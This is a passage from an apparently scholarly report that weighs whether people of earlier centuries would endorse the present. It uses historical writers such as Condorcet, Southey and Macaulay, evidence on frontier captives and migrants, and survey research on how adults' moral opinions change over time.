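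Condorcet, a mathematician and philosopher, came closer to describing the present. He wrote his *Sketch for a Historical Picture of the Progress of the Human Mind* while hiding from the French revolutionary government, which had ordered his arrest, and he died in a cell in March 1794, a year before the book came out. He expected slavery and colonial rule to end, women to gain equal rights, and farmers to grow more food on less land. Public funds, calculated using probability, would pay pensions to the old and to widows. Medicine would lengthen life with no limit he could name. He also expected that tyrants and priests would eventually exist only in history books and on the stage. The present would disappoint him there, since several billion people still practise a religion.

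In the *Sketch*, Condorcet also thought that if the population ever grew too large, people would choose to have fewer children, because they would see that their duty to future children was to make them happy, not to bring them into existence. In his *Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798), the English clergyman Thomas Malthus took this as an allusion to promiscuity "or to something else as unnatural", and answered that most men would think it destroyed virtue and purity of manners. Most married couples in rich countries now use contraception, and few of them regard it as a threat to virtue. Many of Condorcet's educated contemporaries would have been appalled by the limits on births that he hoped for.

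### Southey's ghost of Thomas More

Robert Southey, Britain's Poet Laureate, came closest to posing this report's question. His *Sir Thomas More* (1829) is a series of imaginary conversations, and a shortened version appeared in 1887 as *Colloquies on Society*. On a November evening in 1817, the ghost of Thomas More, whom Henry VIII had executed, visits the library of Montesinos, a character who stands for Southey. More has come to compare Southey's England with the England he knew.

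The ghost is better placed to judge than any living visitor could be. He has watched his country for three centuries, he reasons from a fuller knowledge of the past, and he says that the dead have shed the passions that cloud people's understanding, though he can't foresee the future. His verdict is therefore closer to idealized than to immediate endorsement, at least as Southey conceived it.

The verdict is mostly unfavourable. More's ghost grants that England has made improvements "of the utmost value" and that surgery has advanced greatly, but he denies that everyone has benefited. He thinks the labouring poor eat worse than when they hunted, fished and kept herds, and that they are colder, except near the coal mines, because they have lost the woods and the common land where they cut turf. He adds that ships have brought them foreign diseases on top of the old ones, and that they are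 less religious and less contented. Montesinos, the more hopeful of the two, concedes that if society stopped where it was, most people would have lost more than they gained over the past thousand years.

More's ghost makes his most uncomfortable argument about serfdom. He argues that a serf, because he belonged to the estate much as the cattle did, could count on being fed and did not have to worry about supporting his family. The free labourer who replaced him could lose his work at any time. The ghost still calls slavery intolerable on Christian principles. When Montesinos mentions a planter who boasted of branding people with a silver instrument, the ghost replies that the man deserved a flogging at a gilt whipping-post. But he complains that labourers gained independence but lost security, while landlords and governments stopped feeling responsible for them. He points out that people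 die of cold and hunger in London every winter, although England is the richest nation in the world.

Present-day London would answer part of this complaint. Pensions, unemployment benefit and public hospitals now do much of what the ghost believed a good lord once did, without anyone being owned. London would not answer his complaint about religion, since fewer than half the people of England and Wales called themselves Christian in the 2021 census. The ghost puts the struggle between religion and impiety first among the dangers facing England. In a passage that the critic Thomas Babington Macaulay quoted against the book, he asks how the laws can allow unbelievers to exist as a party. The other dangers he names are the renewed quarrel between Catholics and Protestants, the rise of democracy, and the growth of a factory population that suffered whenever trade was bad.

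Some of his fears were well founded. He warns that a foreign disease could arrive in any season and spread fast through crowded cities, and cholera reached England in 1831, two years after the book came out. He also doubts that vaccination has beaten smallpox. He was right that a single vaccination did not protect people for life, but smallpox has since disappeared from the world.

In reply, Montesinos points to the milder criminal law, the end of the slave trade, and the prospect of savings banks and schools for the poor. He hopes that cheap books will improve people, and he defends the newspapers, despite their faults, because officials no longer dare to be as corrupt as they were fifty years earlier. He even thinks that a lasting peace among the Christian states may one day seem possible. But he wants religion in every part of a child's instruction and doubts that the other improvements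 can last without it. Modern Europe has most of what he hoped for, but without religion in every part of a child's instruction.

The two also discuss an essay by Immanuel Kant. In Southey's summary, people who pursue their own purposes advance a plan of nature that they would care little about even if they saw it. This is a more cheerful version of Hanson's claim that progress happened partly because people did not see what was coming. The ghost replies that any society that leaves some people's moral and intellectual powers uncultivated is acting against the will of God. No government of his day would have met this standard. Schooling today comes much closer to meeting it than schooling in 1535 or 1829 did, though the ghost would hardly accept a moral education without the Gospel.

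### Macaulay's reply and his forecast for 1930

Macaulay, a Whig about to enter Parliament, ridiculed the device in his review *Southey's Colloquies on Society* (1830). "A ghost brought in to say what any man might have said!" he wrote, and he described the conversations as being between two Southeys, equally angry and equally unreasonable. This is partly unfair, since Montesinos does argue back. But the complaint applies to anyone who invents a visitor from the past. The author supplies the visitor's opinions, and the longer the visitor has supposedly reflected, the more authority those opinions seem to have.

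Macaulay agreed that the wisest and best people ought to guide society, but he called this useless advice, asking, "Whose opinion is to decide who are the wisest and best?" The idealization argument has the same problem, since someone must decide what counts as careful reflection. He also thought that people who live under an arrangement know something about it that its designers don't, and he compared Southey's ideal rulers to a shoemaker in a comedy who insists that a customer's shoe doesn't pinch.

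Macaulay relied on figures to judge living standards, whereas Southey had compared farming with manufacturing by looking from a hillside at pretty old cottages and ugly new ones. In the year to March 1825, parishes in rural Sussex spent about twenty shillings per inhabitant on poor relief, while those in industrial Lancashire spent four. In Manchester, about one person in 28 died each year in the middle of the 18th century, and about one in 45 by 1830. Macaulay thought that people who lived longer could hardly be worse off physically. He added that the parish poor of his day ate wheat bread, whereas labourers in the 16th century had been glad to get barley.

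Liberty Fund, in *Lord Macaulay writes a devastating review of Southey's Colloquies*, credits Macaulay with exposing Southey's ignorance of how the working class lived. Later research is more favourable to Southey. In the 1950s the economists Henry Phelps Brown and Sheila Hopkins estimated that a builder's wages in southern England bought more food and other necessities around 1500 than in the 1820s, and did not recover until late in the 19th century. Other researchers have since dated the recovery earlier, but many still find that labourers lived comparatively well in the decades after the Black Death. In 1842 the reformer Edwin Chadwick reported that labourers and their families died at an average age of 17 in Manchester and 38 in rural Rutland. Manchester's average is so low partly because growing towns have more children and many of the dead were very young, but it still shows that Macaulay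 was too quick to dismiss the harm factory towns were doing.

Macaulay's long-run predictions were much better. He said that many people would think him insane if he predicted that by 1930 fifty million people would live in the British Isles, with better food, clothes and houses than the English of his day, and with unknown kinds of machines in every home. About 49 million people lived there in 1930, and the rest was roughly right too. Econlib (2011) judged his predictions very good, even though Britain was in the Depression by 1930. He was wrong that everyone would travel by steam and that farmers would cultivate the top of Ben Nevis. His worst mistake concerned the years in between. He wrote that hunger like that of eastern France in 1817, when people ate nettles, was unheard of even in Ireland, but about a million people died in the Irish famine that began in 1845.

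Macaulay also imagined telling the Parliament of 1720 how rich England would be in 1830. The members would have believed it as readily as *Gulliver's Travels*, he wrote, because almost everyone takes the conditions they are used to for the necessary state of things. On this account, people of the past would have disbelieved a description of the present, which is different from finding it repugnant. A member who came to believe the forecast would presumably have been pleased, but Macaulay had chosen only things that nearly everybody wants. His forecast does not include votes for women, and he was confident that Christianity would outlast its critics without help from the law.

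### Pius IX and the Syllabus of Errors

The clearest written rejections of the present come from writers defending an institution. In December 1864 Pope Pius IX issued the *Syllabus of Errors*, a list of eighty propositions that Catholics were to regard as false. The last was that the pope can and should reconcile himself with "progress, liberalism and modern civilization". Others were that the state should be separate from the Church, that everyone is free to adopt whatever religion seems true to them, that civil courts may grant divorces, and that public schools should be free of Church control. Most Western countries now take nearly all of these for granted.

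The final article looks less sweeping in context. It refers to an 1861 speech in which Pius refused to accept a "civilization" that he thought was designed to weaken the Church. Félix Dupanloup, the bishop of Orléans, explained this in an 1865 pamphlet, and hundreds of bishops thanked him. Pius did not object to technology, and he brought railways and gas lighting to his own territory. He would have gladly used modern trains but objected to most modern constitutions. In 1965 the Second Vatican Council declared that people have a right to religious freedom, so his successors came to accept part of what he had rejected.

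### Enslaved people and women

In April 1773, four men in Boston wrote to members of the Massachusetts legislature on behalf of the province's enslaved people. They asked for one day a week to work for themselves so that they could buy the rest of their time. Once they had earned enough, they planned to leave and settle on the coast of Africa. They had no doubt that slavery was wrong, but they do not seem to have expected a Massachusetts in which they could live as equals. The future they asked for was much more modest than the one that came about.

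Ottobah Cugoano, whom slave traders kidnapped as a boy in what is now Ghana, published a book in 1787 calling for Britain to end the slave trade and slavery itself, and to send warships to the African coast to stop the traders. The Royal Navy began to do so in 1808. Cugoano argued from scripture and warned that God would punish Britain. The constitution that Toussaint Louverture, a former slave, issued in Saint-Domingue in 1801 also combined opposition to slavery with religion. It abolished slavery forever, but it made Catholicism the only public religion and prohibited divorce. An assembly made up mostly of planters drafted the text, so it isn't enough to show what the former slaves believed. It does show that people could detest slavery while wanting much the same family law as the Catholic Church.

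More writing by women has survived, though most of it came from the educated classes. In *A Vindication of the Rights of Woman* (1792), Mary Wollstonecraft asked for day schools where boys and girls would learn together. She wanted women to be able to practise medicine and run businesses. She also hinted that women ought to have representatives in government, and expected her readers to laugh. Her case rested on the belief that God gave women reason and an immortal soul, and she counted raising children among a woman's chief duties. She would probably welcome most of the changes in women's legal position since then, but might be puzzled that few people who defend those changes now appeal to God.

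Other women rejected Wollstonecraft's demands. Hannah More, one of the best-selling English authors of the time, told a friend that people had pestered her to read the *Vindication* and that she was determined not to. More supported other reforms, though. She campaigned against the slave trade and set up schools for poor children.

### The reactions by domain

| Domain | What some of them hoped for | What some of them feared or rejected | What they hardly imagined |
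|---|---|---|---|
| Health and wealth | Cures for disease, long lives, plenty of food, pensions | Epidemics, factory towns, insecure work | Damage to the climate from burning fuel |
| Government | An end to slavery and tyranny, honest officials, lasting peace | Democracy, a free press, a state without a church | Nuclear weapons |
| Religion | One simple worship, or no priests at all | Organised unbelief, freedom of worship | Widespread indifference to religion in countries that remain stable |
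| Family | Equal rights and schooling for women | Contraception, divorce | Marriage between people of the same sex |

Nobody in this group objected to better health in itself. Even the ghost, who says that a religious mind does not count sickness and death as evils, wants fewer people to fall sick. According to the repugnance argument, people of 1800 would have recoiled from important parts of the present. These writers therefore give that claim good support on religion and the family, some on government, and almost none on medicine. Condorcet and Southey would have objected to the present state of religion for opposite reasons, Condorcet because so much of it remains and Southey because so little does.

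These writers judged imagined futures that differ from the present world. Pius IX was thinking of governments that had taken Church land and closed monasteries, and he had never seen a secular state in which Catholics worship undisturbed. The texts do not mention some later changes, such as same-sex marriage, so we cannot tell from them whether the writers would have come to accept those changes. Readers also remember Condorcet and Macaulay partly because so much of what they expected happened, while the many forecasts that failed are out of print.

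Some people did not publish their opinions because they were afraid. Around 1785 the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham wrote an essay arguing that the law should not punish sex between men, and that other people's disgust was no reason to do so. He did not publish it, and it first appeared in 1978. Surviving books therefore probably make past opinion look more uniform than it was, and any language model trained on them would have the same bias.

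The poor, including the farm labourers whose welfare Southey and Macaulay disputed, left the least writing of all. But in the autumn of 1830, a few months after Macaulay's review came out, farmers across southern England began to receive threatening letters, many of them signed "Captain Swing". The writers demanded higher wages and the removal of threshing machines, which were taking away the labourers' winter work. They objected to what the machines were doing to them that year, and gave no opinion on whether their great-grandchildren would be better off.

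## People who moved between very different societies

Nobody from two centuries ago can judge the present world, so the closest real cases are people who entered a society very unlike their own and whose opinion of it was recorded. Some were guests for a few months, others were prisoners, and many millions today are migrants. Their first reactions amount to immediate endorsement or a refusal of it. Their opinions after ten or twenty years are a kind of later endorsement or refusal, though it is unclear how far living in the new society shaped those opinions. The most useful evidence would be what people did when they could easily have either stayed or gone home, but hardly anyone has been in that position.

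### Guests who judged on sight

In 1562 three Tupinambá men from the coast of Brazil met Charles IX of France, then twelve years old, at Rouen. Montaigne writes in *On Cannibals* (1580) that somebody asked them what had struck them most, and that they named three things, one of which he forgot. They found it strange that so many tall, bearded, armed men around the king would obey a child instead of choosing one of themselves to command. They had also noticed that some men had every comfort while others, thin with hunger, begged at their doors. The Tupinambá spoke of people as halves of one another, and the three men wondered why the starving halves didn't take the others by the throat or burn down their houses.

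Most French people today would agree with the visitors about both faults, though not about the arson. The visitors knew almost nothing about France, yet their first reaction was closer to later French opinion than most of their hosts' views were. The repugnance argument tends to leave out cases like this, in which something bad looked bad to a stranger straight away.

The record is thin, though. Montaigne learned most of what he knew about the Tupinambá from a servant who had lived among them for several years, and much less from his own conversation with one visitor, which an interpreter translated badly. He wrote the essay at least sixteen years later. He also began a long tradition of using non-European peoples to criticise one's own society, and the two remarks he remembered suit that purpose well. The Tupinambá killed and ate some of their prisoners of war, and nobody recorded whether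 the visitors thought less of the French for not doing so.

In 1772 the trader George Cartwright took an Inuit man called Attuiock from Labrador to London. According to Cartwright, after a long walk through the city Attuiock complained of "too many houses; too much smoke; too many people" and wished he were back where the seals were plentiful. The next year, smallpox killed him and three of his four companions before they could get home.

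The British watched Mai, whom they called Omai, far more closely. A young man from the Pacific island of Ra'iatea, he joined one of the ships on James Cook's second voyage and reached England in July 1774. Within days he had met George III. He sat for Joshua Reynolds and stayed in country houses as the guest of the naturalist Joseph Banks and the Earl of Sandwich. He had come hoping the British would help him win back his family's land, which warriors from Bora Bora had driven them off.

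Mai's hosts recorded few of his opinions, though they wrote a great deal about his manners. One exception comes from Granville Sharp, the anti-slavery campaigner, who taught him reading and religion. Mai told Sharp that two wives were very good and three were better still. Sharp asked how he would like another man to love his wife, and added that women minded such things as much as men did. Mai then laid some pens on the table. One stood for a lord he had stayed with, almost certainly Sandwich, and another, close beside it, for the lord's mistress. A third, some way off, stood for the lord's wife, who Mai said was crying. He may have been accepting Sharp's argument or pointing out that English nobles behaved much like nobles where he came from, and was probably doing a bit of both.

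Cook took Mai back in 1776. He wrote that Mai could hardly hold back his tears when they talked about his friends in England, but that his eyes sparkled with joy when they spoke of his islands. The ships' carpenters built Mai a house on Huahine, near Ra'iatea, and he died there a few years later. He had always meant to return, so his going home doesn't show that he rejected Britain. His sadness about his friends there doesn't show that he endorsed its institutions either.

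### Captives on the American frontier

Many people in the British colonies believed that anyone who had tried both colonial and Native American life preferred the second. In a 1753 letter to the London merchant Peter Collinson (Teaching American History, *Letter to Peter Collinson*), Benjamin Franklin wrote that if an Indian child raised by colonists visited his relations once, nobody could persuade him to come back. He also wrote that white people whom Indians had captured young, and whose friends had ransomed them, soon grew disgusted with English life and escaped at the first good opportunity. Franklin thought the preference was natural to Indians not merely "as Indians, but as men". He attributed it to a human liking for ease and a dislike of the work and worry that colonial life required, so he did not mean it as praise of Native life.

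The French-born writer Hector St. John de Crèvecoeur claimed in 1782 that thousands of Europeans had become Indians and that not one Indian had become European by choice. In "The White Indians of Colonial America" (1975), the historian James Axtell tried to explain this pattern. Many Native nations took captives partly to replace relatives who had died. Families washed and dressed the newcomers, gave them names and a place among their kin, and patiently taught them the language and skills. Axtell thought that captives stayed because they found affection, a strong community and a good deal of freedom. Captives adapted much more easily if they were taken as children and kept for years, as his most convincing converts were. When Colonel Henry Bouquet forced the Ohio nations to hand over more than 200 captives in 1764, many of the children wept at leaving the only parents they could remember,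 and the Shawnee had to tie up some of the captives to deliver them.

Alden Vaughan and Daniel Richter complained that Axtell had explained the pattern without first testing whether it existed. In *Crossing the Cultural Divide* (1980), they tested it on 1,641 New Englanders whom Indian or French forces captured between 1675 and 1763. They relied mostly on records that two antiquarians, Alice Baker and Emma Coleman, had spent decades collecting. At least 754 of the captives got home. Only 24 certainly stayed with Indians and another 28 may have, at most 3.2 percent of the total. At least 202 chose to stay with the French in Canada, who were Catholics and enemies but lived in a way New Englanders would have found much more familiar.

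The figure of 3.2 percent understates the attraction somewhat, since it counts soldiers in French prisons and people who died on the march. Among captives known to have spent the last part of their captivity with Indians, the 24 certain cases come to 6.2 percent, and all 52 would come to about 13 percent. Even that is far lower than Franklin's account suggests. Another 361 captives vanished from the records. Vaughan and Richter think most of them died, partly because about half were soldiers or sailors, whose death rate was high. Records of captivity elsewhere are worse. Washington State University's *Captivity Narratives* quotes a scholar who warns that the overall numbers are "imprecise and unreliable".

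Age made an enormous difference. The shares below are for captives who stayed with either the French or the Indians:

| Captives | Share who stayed |
|---|---|
| Aged 16 or over | under 4 percent |
| Girls aged 7 to 15 | almost 54 percent |
| Boys aged 7 to 15 | under 30 percent |
| Children aged 2 to 6 | about 18 percent |

The low figure for the youngest children is odd. More than a fifth of them disappeared from the records. Most of those probably died, but some may have grown up in Canada without anyone in New England learning of it.

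Joseph Norman Heard (1977) had reached a similar result about age from a different kind of evidence. *The Assimilation of Captives on the American Frontier* draws on the stories of more than 100 people taken between 1528 and 1885. Children captured before puberty almost always took on the Indian way of life, while older captives usually still wanted to leave. Longer captivity changed people more, but many children had changed a great deal within months. Rough treatment slowed assimilation but did not prevent it, and neither the captive's background nor the tribe's customs made much difference. Most of these stories come from captives who returned, however, so people who stayed for good and never spoke to a journalist or a minister are largely missing.

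This dissertation became the centre of an argument in 2021. In *The Dawn of Everything*, the anthropologist David Graeber and the archaeologist David Wengrow twice claimed that settlers captured or adopted by Indigenous societies "almost invariably" chose to stay, while Indigenous people in European societies almost always chose to leave. They used the claim to argue that people who know both kinds of society prefer the freer one. In *David Graeber and David Wengrow’s Anarchist History of Humanity*, published in The Nation, the historian Daniel Immerwahr called the claim "ballistically false". He pointed out that their only scholarly authority for it was Heard's dissertation, which argues that people of every background reacted to captivity in much the same way. He also named captives who went home, including Mary Rowlandson, who wrote a famous account of her captivity, and the frontiersman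 Daniel Boone.

Immerwahr is right about the contrast between the two peoples, on which Graeber and Wengrow's argument depends. Heard reports that a considerable number of white captives resisted rescue, so half of Graeber and Wengrow's claim has some support if it is limited to children. But he also found Native children who became attached to white families in the same way. Lydia Carter, an Osage girl, ran into the woods after two years with a missionary family to avoid returning to her nation. Two Waco girls screamed and cried when they had to rejoin their people in 1843. Bill Hockley, a Comanche whom whites captured at 14, went back when he could, but his sister Maria, who was 11, forgot her language. Heard acknowledges that he had few such cases. Still, they fit the simple explanation that children become attached to whoever brings them up kindly much better than the idea that the children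 compared the two societies fairly and preferred one.

In nearly every version of the thought experiment, the visitor from the past is a grown man. If adults in an unfamiliar society behave as the New England captives did, he would probably keep most of his old opinions for as long as he lived here. A seven-year-old from his village might well endorse the present by the age of ten, but we would learn almost nothing from her endorsement.

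### Whether they could have gone home

Heard warns that captives who refused to return may have acted from shame instead of preference, and that those who never tried to escape may have feared being caught. Raiders took Mary Jemison from Pennsylvania in her early teens, and she lived with the Seneca for the rest of her life. When she had the chance to leave after the American Revolution, she stayed partly because she expected her white relatives to despise her Indian children, so her choice is as much evidence about the society she came from as about the Seneca.

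Eunice Williams came closer to choosing freely. Raiders took her from Deerfield, Massachusetts, in 1704, when she was seven, and she grew up and married in a Catholic Mohawk community near Montreal. Her father, a minister, begged her to come home, but she refused. From 1740 she visited her New England relatives several times, always returning to Canada. She had seen both places as an adult and nobody was holding her, but she had a husband and children in Canada and had forgotten English.

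Women may also have had better reasons than men to stay. Ebhardt argues in *Captive Women* that women who accepted adoption by the Iroquois found that they held powerful positions and that men did not coerce them, so the life was often preferable to the one white society offered. In Vaughan and Richter's count, almost a third of the female captives refused to return, compared with fewer than one in ten of the males. But girls were also more likely to marry young in Canada, and most of those who refused had stayed with French families rather than the Iroquois.

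Whether captives went home depended heavily on governments. In the first two wars between England and France, about 20 percent of the captives from New England are known to have refused to return. In the third, King George's War in the 1740s, only four or five stayed, and more than 60 percent came back through ransom or exchange. Vaughan and Richter think the likely reason is that in 1750 both governments ordered their American governors to give up all prisoners. New Englanders' preferences had presumably not changed that much within a generation. Vaughan and Richter also list 38 people who stayed with their captors and later returned, and another twelve who returned against their will. These fifty people probably knew both ways of life better than anyone else in the colonies, but almost none of them left an account.

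Native people who tried colonial or American life had a harder choice, because the newcomers were rarely willing to treat them as equals. An Indian family that adopted a white child treated her as its own, whereas even kindly boarding-school teachers let Indian pupils know they considered Indians inferior. Thomas Wildcat Alford, a Shawnee, left for school at 12 and came home hoping to teach what he had learned. His family received him coldly and suspected he had taken up the white man's religion. Polingaysi Qoyawayma, a Hopi girl, hid under a sheepskin when officials came to collect children for school. Later she stowed away in a wagon to get to a school, and after four years there she decided not to go back. According to Heard, most boarding-school pupils returned to the reservation, while most Native children who grew up in white families wanted to stay.

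People seem to have mainly judged the place a society gave them. Franklin's Indian child may have gone home because Pennsylvania had little to offer an Indian, while a Shawnee family had a great deal to offer an orphan. Similarly, a bishop from the past would judge the present partly by whether he kept his rank or arrived as an old man without identity papers.

### Migrants in surveys

Modern surveys are less vivid but reach many more people, most of whom moved by choice. Researchers can compare migrants' opinions with those of people in the countries they left and the countries they now live in. In 2012 the political scientists Pippa Norris and Ronald Inglehart did this for Muslims in the West. They pooled interviews from two international survey projects, carried out between 1981 and 2007 in 22 Western countries and 20 where Muslims are the largest group. On matters such as religion, sexual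 morality and the equality of men and women, Muslims living in the West stood on average roughly midway between people in the two groups of countries. Norris and Inglehart concluded that migrants gradually absorb much of the culture around them.

A national survey of a thousand people includes few Muslims, so researchers had to pool many surveys. The average therefore combines communities that differ greatly. In 2009 Gallup asked about 500 Muslims each in France, Germany and Britain whether homosexual acts were morally acceptable. In France 35 percent said yes, compared with 78 percent of the general public. The figures were 19 and 68 percent in Germany, and zero and 58 percent in Britain. This could mean that living in France changes migrants' views more than living in Britain does. But French Muslims come mostly from North Africa, German Muslims from Turkey and British Muslims from South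 Asia, so differences of origin might account for much of the gap. The result of zero also raises doubts about how candid people were with interviewers.

Change over time is easier to see in the United States. In 2007 the Pew Research Center asked about 1,000 American Muslims whether society should accept homosexuality, and 27 percent said it should. In 2017, 52 percent of a new sample of the same size said so, and more than half of the adults in that sample were immigrants. The American public moved in the same direction over those ten years, so the migrants were adapting to a country that was changing quickly, and some of the rise came from younger Muslims who had grown up there.

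In 2014, the sociologists Antje Röder and Peter Mühlau used the European Social Survey to study immigrants' views on gender roles. Immigrants from countries where men and women were very unequal supported equality less than people in their new countries did. The old country's influence weakened the longer they stayed, and was weaker still in their children. This resembles what happened to the captives, but it was slower and much less dramatic.

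In a smaller study in 2011, the psychologists Benjamin Cheung, Maciej Chudek and Steven Heine asked some 230 immigrants from Hong Kong to Vancouver how strongly they identified with Canadian culture. Those who had arrived young identified with it more the longer they had lived there, but those who had arrived as older adults did not. Identifying with Canada isn't the same as agreeing with Canadians about women or gay people, but the result again suggests that an adult visitor from the past might live among us for decades without adopting our views.

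All of these studies compare people who have been in a country for twenty years with others who have been there for two, but the groups differ in more than length of residence. The earlier arrivals left a different country, maybe for different reasons, and those who disliked the new one most may already have gone home. About a third of the Europeans who moved to the United States in the decades before the First World War went back. Many had only planned to stay long enough to save money for land, but the unhappy presumably left too, so a survey of those who remained would have overstated how much living in America won migrants over. The best remedy would be to interview people before they leave and follow them for years, wherever they end up, but researchers have rarely managed this.

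Self-selection also affects the answers of recent arrivals. In 2016 German researchers interviewed 2,349 refugees, most of whom had been in the country for less than three years. Ninety-six percent said that a country should have a democratic system, against 95 percent of Germans, and 92 percent in both groups supported equal rights for men and women. But 29 percent of the refugees thought that a wife who earned more than her husband was bound to cause trouble, compared with 18 percent of Germans. Refugees from dictatorships have unusually good reasons to favour democracy, and those waiting for an asylum decision also have good reasons to say they favour it. The people they left behind might have answered quite differently.

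### Contemporaries are not ancestors

A deeper problem with treating any of these people as stand-ins for the past is that they moved between societies of the same period. A migrant from rural Pakistan to Bradford has probably had vaccinations and seen British television, and she may have cousins in the next street. Pakistan has also changed since 1800. Its law against sex between men comes from the penal code that the British brought to India in 1860, so a migrant who defends it in Bradford is defending a Victorian English rule. Likewise, English captives among the Mohawk and the Shawnee were not living in an earlier stage of English history, whatever the colonists believed.

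Migrants also keep much that a visitor from the past would lose. They can phone their mothers, and in most large cities they can find their own food and a place to worship among people who share their views. The Burgundian priest would find a Catholic church in Dijon, but the Mass and much of what the congregation believed would surprise him, and everyone he had known would be dead. He would probably have a harder time than a migrant, though he would not face the choice between two living families that kept Eunice Williams travelling back and forth.

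Migrants' votes on the future of the countries they left come closer to the judgment the nobleman of 1512 would have to make. In April 2017 Turkey held a referendum on giving its president much greater powers, and Turkish citizens abroad could vote. In Germany 63 percent of voters said yes, against 51 percent overall. Fewer than half of the eligible Turks in Germany voted, people who had given up Turkish citizenship could not, and many families had come from conservative parts of Anatolia. But these voters had chosen to live, often for decades, under a parliamentary government with strong courts, and most did not vote for the same in Turkey.

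## People who lived through large moral change

People can also end up in a very different society by growing old in the same place. Pollsters have asked Americans the same questions for decades, so researchers can check whether the people who disapproved of a moral change came to endorse it or died before those who approved.

One of the longest polling series concerns marriage between Black and white people. When Gallup first asked about it in 1958, 4 percent of American adults approved. In 1968, a year after the Supreme Court struck down the remaining state bans, 20 percent approved. Until 1983 more people disapproved than approved, according to Gallup's *Record-High 86% Approve of Black-White Marriages*. Approval first passed half in 1997, thirty years after the ruling, when it jumped from 48 to 64 percent, and it reached 94 percent in 2021, according to Gallup's *U.S. Approval of Interracial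 Marriage at New High of 94%* (2021).

Some people approved of interracial marriage much earlier than others. In 1968, 56 percent of non-white adults approved, compared with 17 percent of white adults. Not everyone who disapproved wanted a ban. *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (Kiley and Vaisey, 2020) reports that just over 40 percent of adults supported a law against interracial marriage in 1972, when most people still disapproved of it. For many people, endorsing the change seems to mean only that they no longer mind it. When the Pew Research Center (2017) asked how the growing number of interracial marriages affected society, 60 percent of Republicans and 45 percent of Democrats said it didn't make much difference.

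### Changed minds and replacement

The percentage of a country's people who hold an opinion can rise because people change their minds, or because older people die and younger people with different opinions replace them. Demographers call the second process *cohort replacement*. A cohort is the people born in a given year or period.

Suppose that approval of some practice rises from 20 to 60 percent over a few decades, and that 40 percent of the adult population dies in that time and newcomers take their place. Among the survivors, approval goes from 20 to 40 percent. Among the newcomers it is 90 percent. The total rise is then

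0.6 × (40 − 20) + 0.4 × (90 − 20) = 12 + 28 = 40 points.

People changing their minds account for 12 points of the fall in disapproval, and generational replacement accounts for 28. Of every 100 people, 80 disapproved at the start. If nobody moved the other way, 12 of those 80 came to accept the practice, 36 were alive and still disapproved at the end, and 32 died disapproving. The country went from mostly opposing the practice to mostly accepting it, but only 15 percent of the original opponents ever accepted it.

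This calculation assumes that the people who died had the same opinions as those who survived, but older people usually approve of such changes less. If only 10 percent of those who died had approved, then about 27 percent of the survivors must have approved at the start. Changed minds would then account for 8 points of the same rise from 20 to 60 percent, and replacement for 32. Researchers therefore need to know people's ages, and preferably to interview the same people more than once.

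Gallup's figures by age give a rough picture of how one generation's views on interracial marriage changed. In 1991, 27 percent of Americans aged 50 or over approved of it. All of them had been at least 16 in 1958, when 4 percent of adults approved. So this generation's views had shifted, but most of its surviving members still did not approve after 33 years, and most of them had died by 2021.

Things went differently for the next generation. Americans aged 50 or over in 2021 had been at least 19 in 1991, and most had been under 50. A little under 60 percent of adults under 50 approved in 1991, and 91 percent of those 50 or over approved in 2021. These figures suggest that about three in four of the younger adults who did not approve in 1991 had come to approve by 2021. The estimate relies on small age groups and ignores the fact that better-educated people, who tend to be more tolerant,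 live longer. Some people may also have still disapproved but been unwilling to say so to a telephone interviewer.

Most of Gallup's over-50s, who went from 27 to 91 percent, were different people at the two dates, so the rise should not be read as one group of people changing their minds. The share of Americans aged 50 or over who looked favourably on unmarried couples living together also rose, from 20 percent in 1994 to 46 percent in 2012, mostly because people who had been young in the 1960s and 1970s turned 50 and replaced older generations.

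### How often adults change their minds for good

Kiley and Vaisey looked for lasting changes of mind in the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running survey of American adults. They used data from three groups of people, each interviewed three times over four years between 2006 and 2014, and examined answers to 183 questions about attitudes and behaviour.

They compared two accounts of how adults answer such questions. On the "active updating" account, an experience changes a person's mind and the new opinion stays until something else changes it. On the "settled dispositions" account, people form a tendency early in life, and their answers later vary around it without moving it. If people update, their latest answer should predict their next one better than an older answer does. If their dispositions are settled, both earlier answers should be equally useful. The two sociologists therefore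 estimated

E(y₃) = α + φβy₂ + (1 − φ)βy₁,

where y₁, y₂ and y₃ are a person's three answers. The number β measures how well the first two answers together predict the third, and φ is the share of the weight that goes to the more recent one. A φ of 0.5 fits settled dispositions, and a φ closer to 1 means more lasting change.

For most questions, φ was between 0.5 and 0.6. One question was whether a woman should be able to get a legal abortion after a rape. Of the 2,259 people who answered it three times, 257 gave a different answer the second time. If all these changes were temporary, about half of the 257, or 129 people, should have given the new answer again the third time. 147 did, so there is evidence of lasting change in only about 18 people, less than 1 percent of the sample. Kiley and Vaisey found no sign of lasting change on 75 of the 183 questions, and no more than 5 percent of people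 seemed to have changed permanently on any question.

Vaisey and Kiley (2021) then tried a different statistical method that treated each of the three groups separately. In *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, they report that settled dispositions fitted better in 71 percent of 536 cases and active updating in 16 percent, with the rest unclear. Updating fitted better in all three groups for only three questions, which were about reading a newspaper, having a gun at home and going to bars.

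If this held for every moral question, nearly all past opponents of a change would have died opposed to it. But the 2020 paper acknowledges an important gap in its method. If everyone shifts by the same amount in the same direction, the shift appears in the constant α and not in φ. Four years is also a short time. Suppose 2 percent of adults permanently change their minds every two years, all in the same direction. A four-year panel would barely detect this, but over thirty years it would add up to 30 points, roughly the change among Americans who were young or middle-aged in 1991.

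Researchers with longer records find more change. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) uses six long-running panels to try to reconcile the short-panel results with growing evidence that people's attitudes shift after major events in their lives. Danigelis and two colleagues (2007) compared 25 GSS surveys from 1972 to 2004 and found significant change within cohorts aged 60 and over, usually towards more tolerance, contrary to the stereotype that old people grow steadily more conservative. The sociologist Stephen Morgan found that white Americans' support for measures to reduce inequality between Black and white people had risen substantially since 2012, by more than cohort replacement could explain.

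The disagreement is partly about how much change counts as a lot. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, a later paper co-written by Kiley, argues that researchers should have been asking how much adults change rather than whether they do. It concludes that people change at least a little on most things. Generational replacement still seems the better default explanation of a slow trend, but it poorly explains the rapid changes in opinion on a few subjects.

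### Same-sex marriage

Gay rights were the clearest exception in Kiley and Vaisey's results. They found lasting change in the answers to all six questions on the subject. Support for legalising marijuana also rose in those years, but they found much weaker signs that individuals had changed their minds about it.

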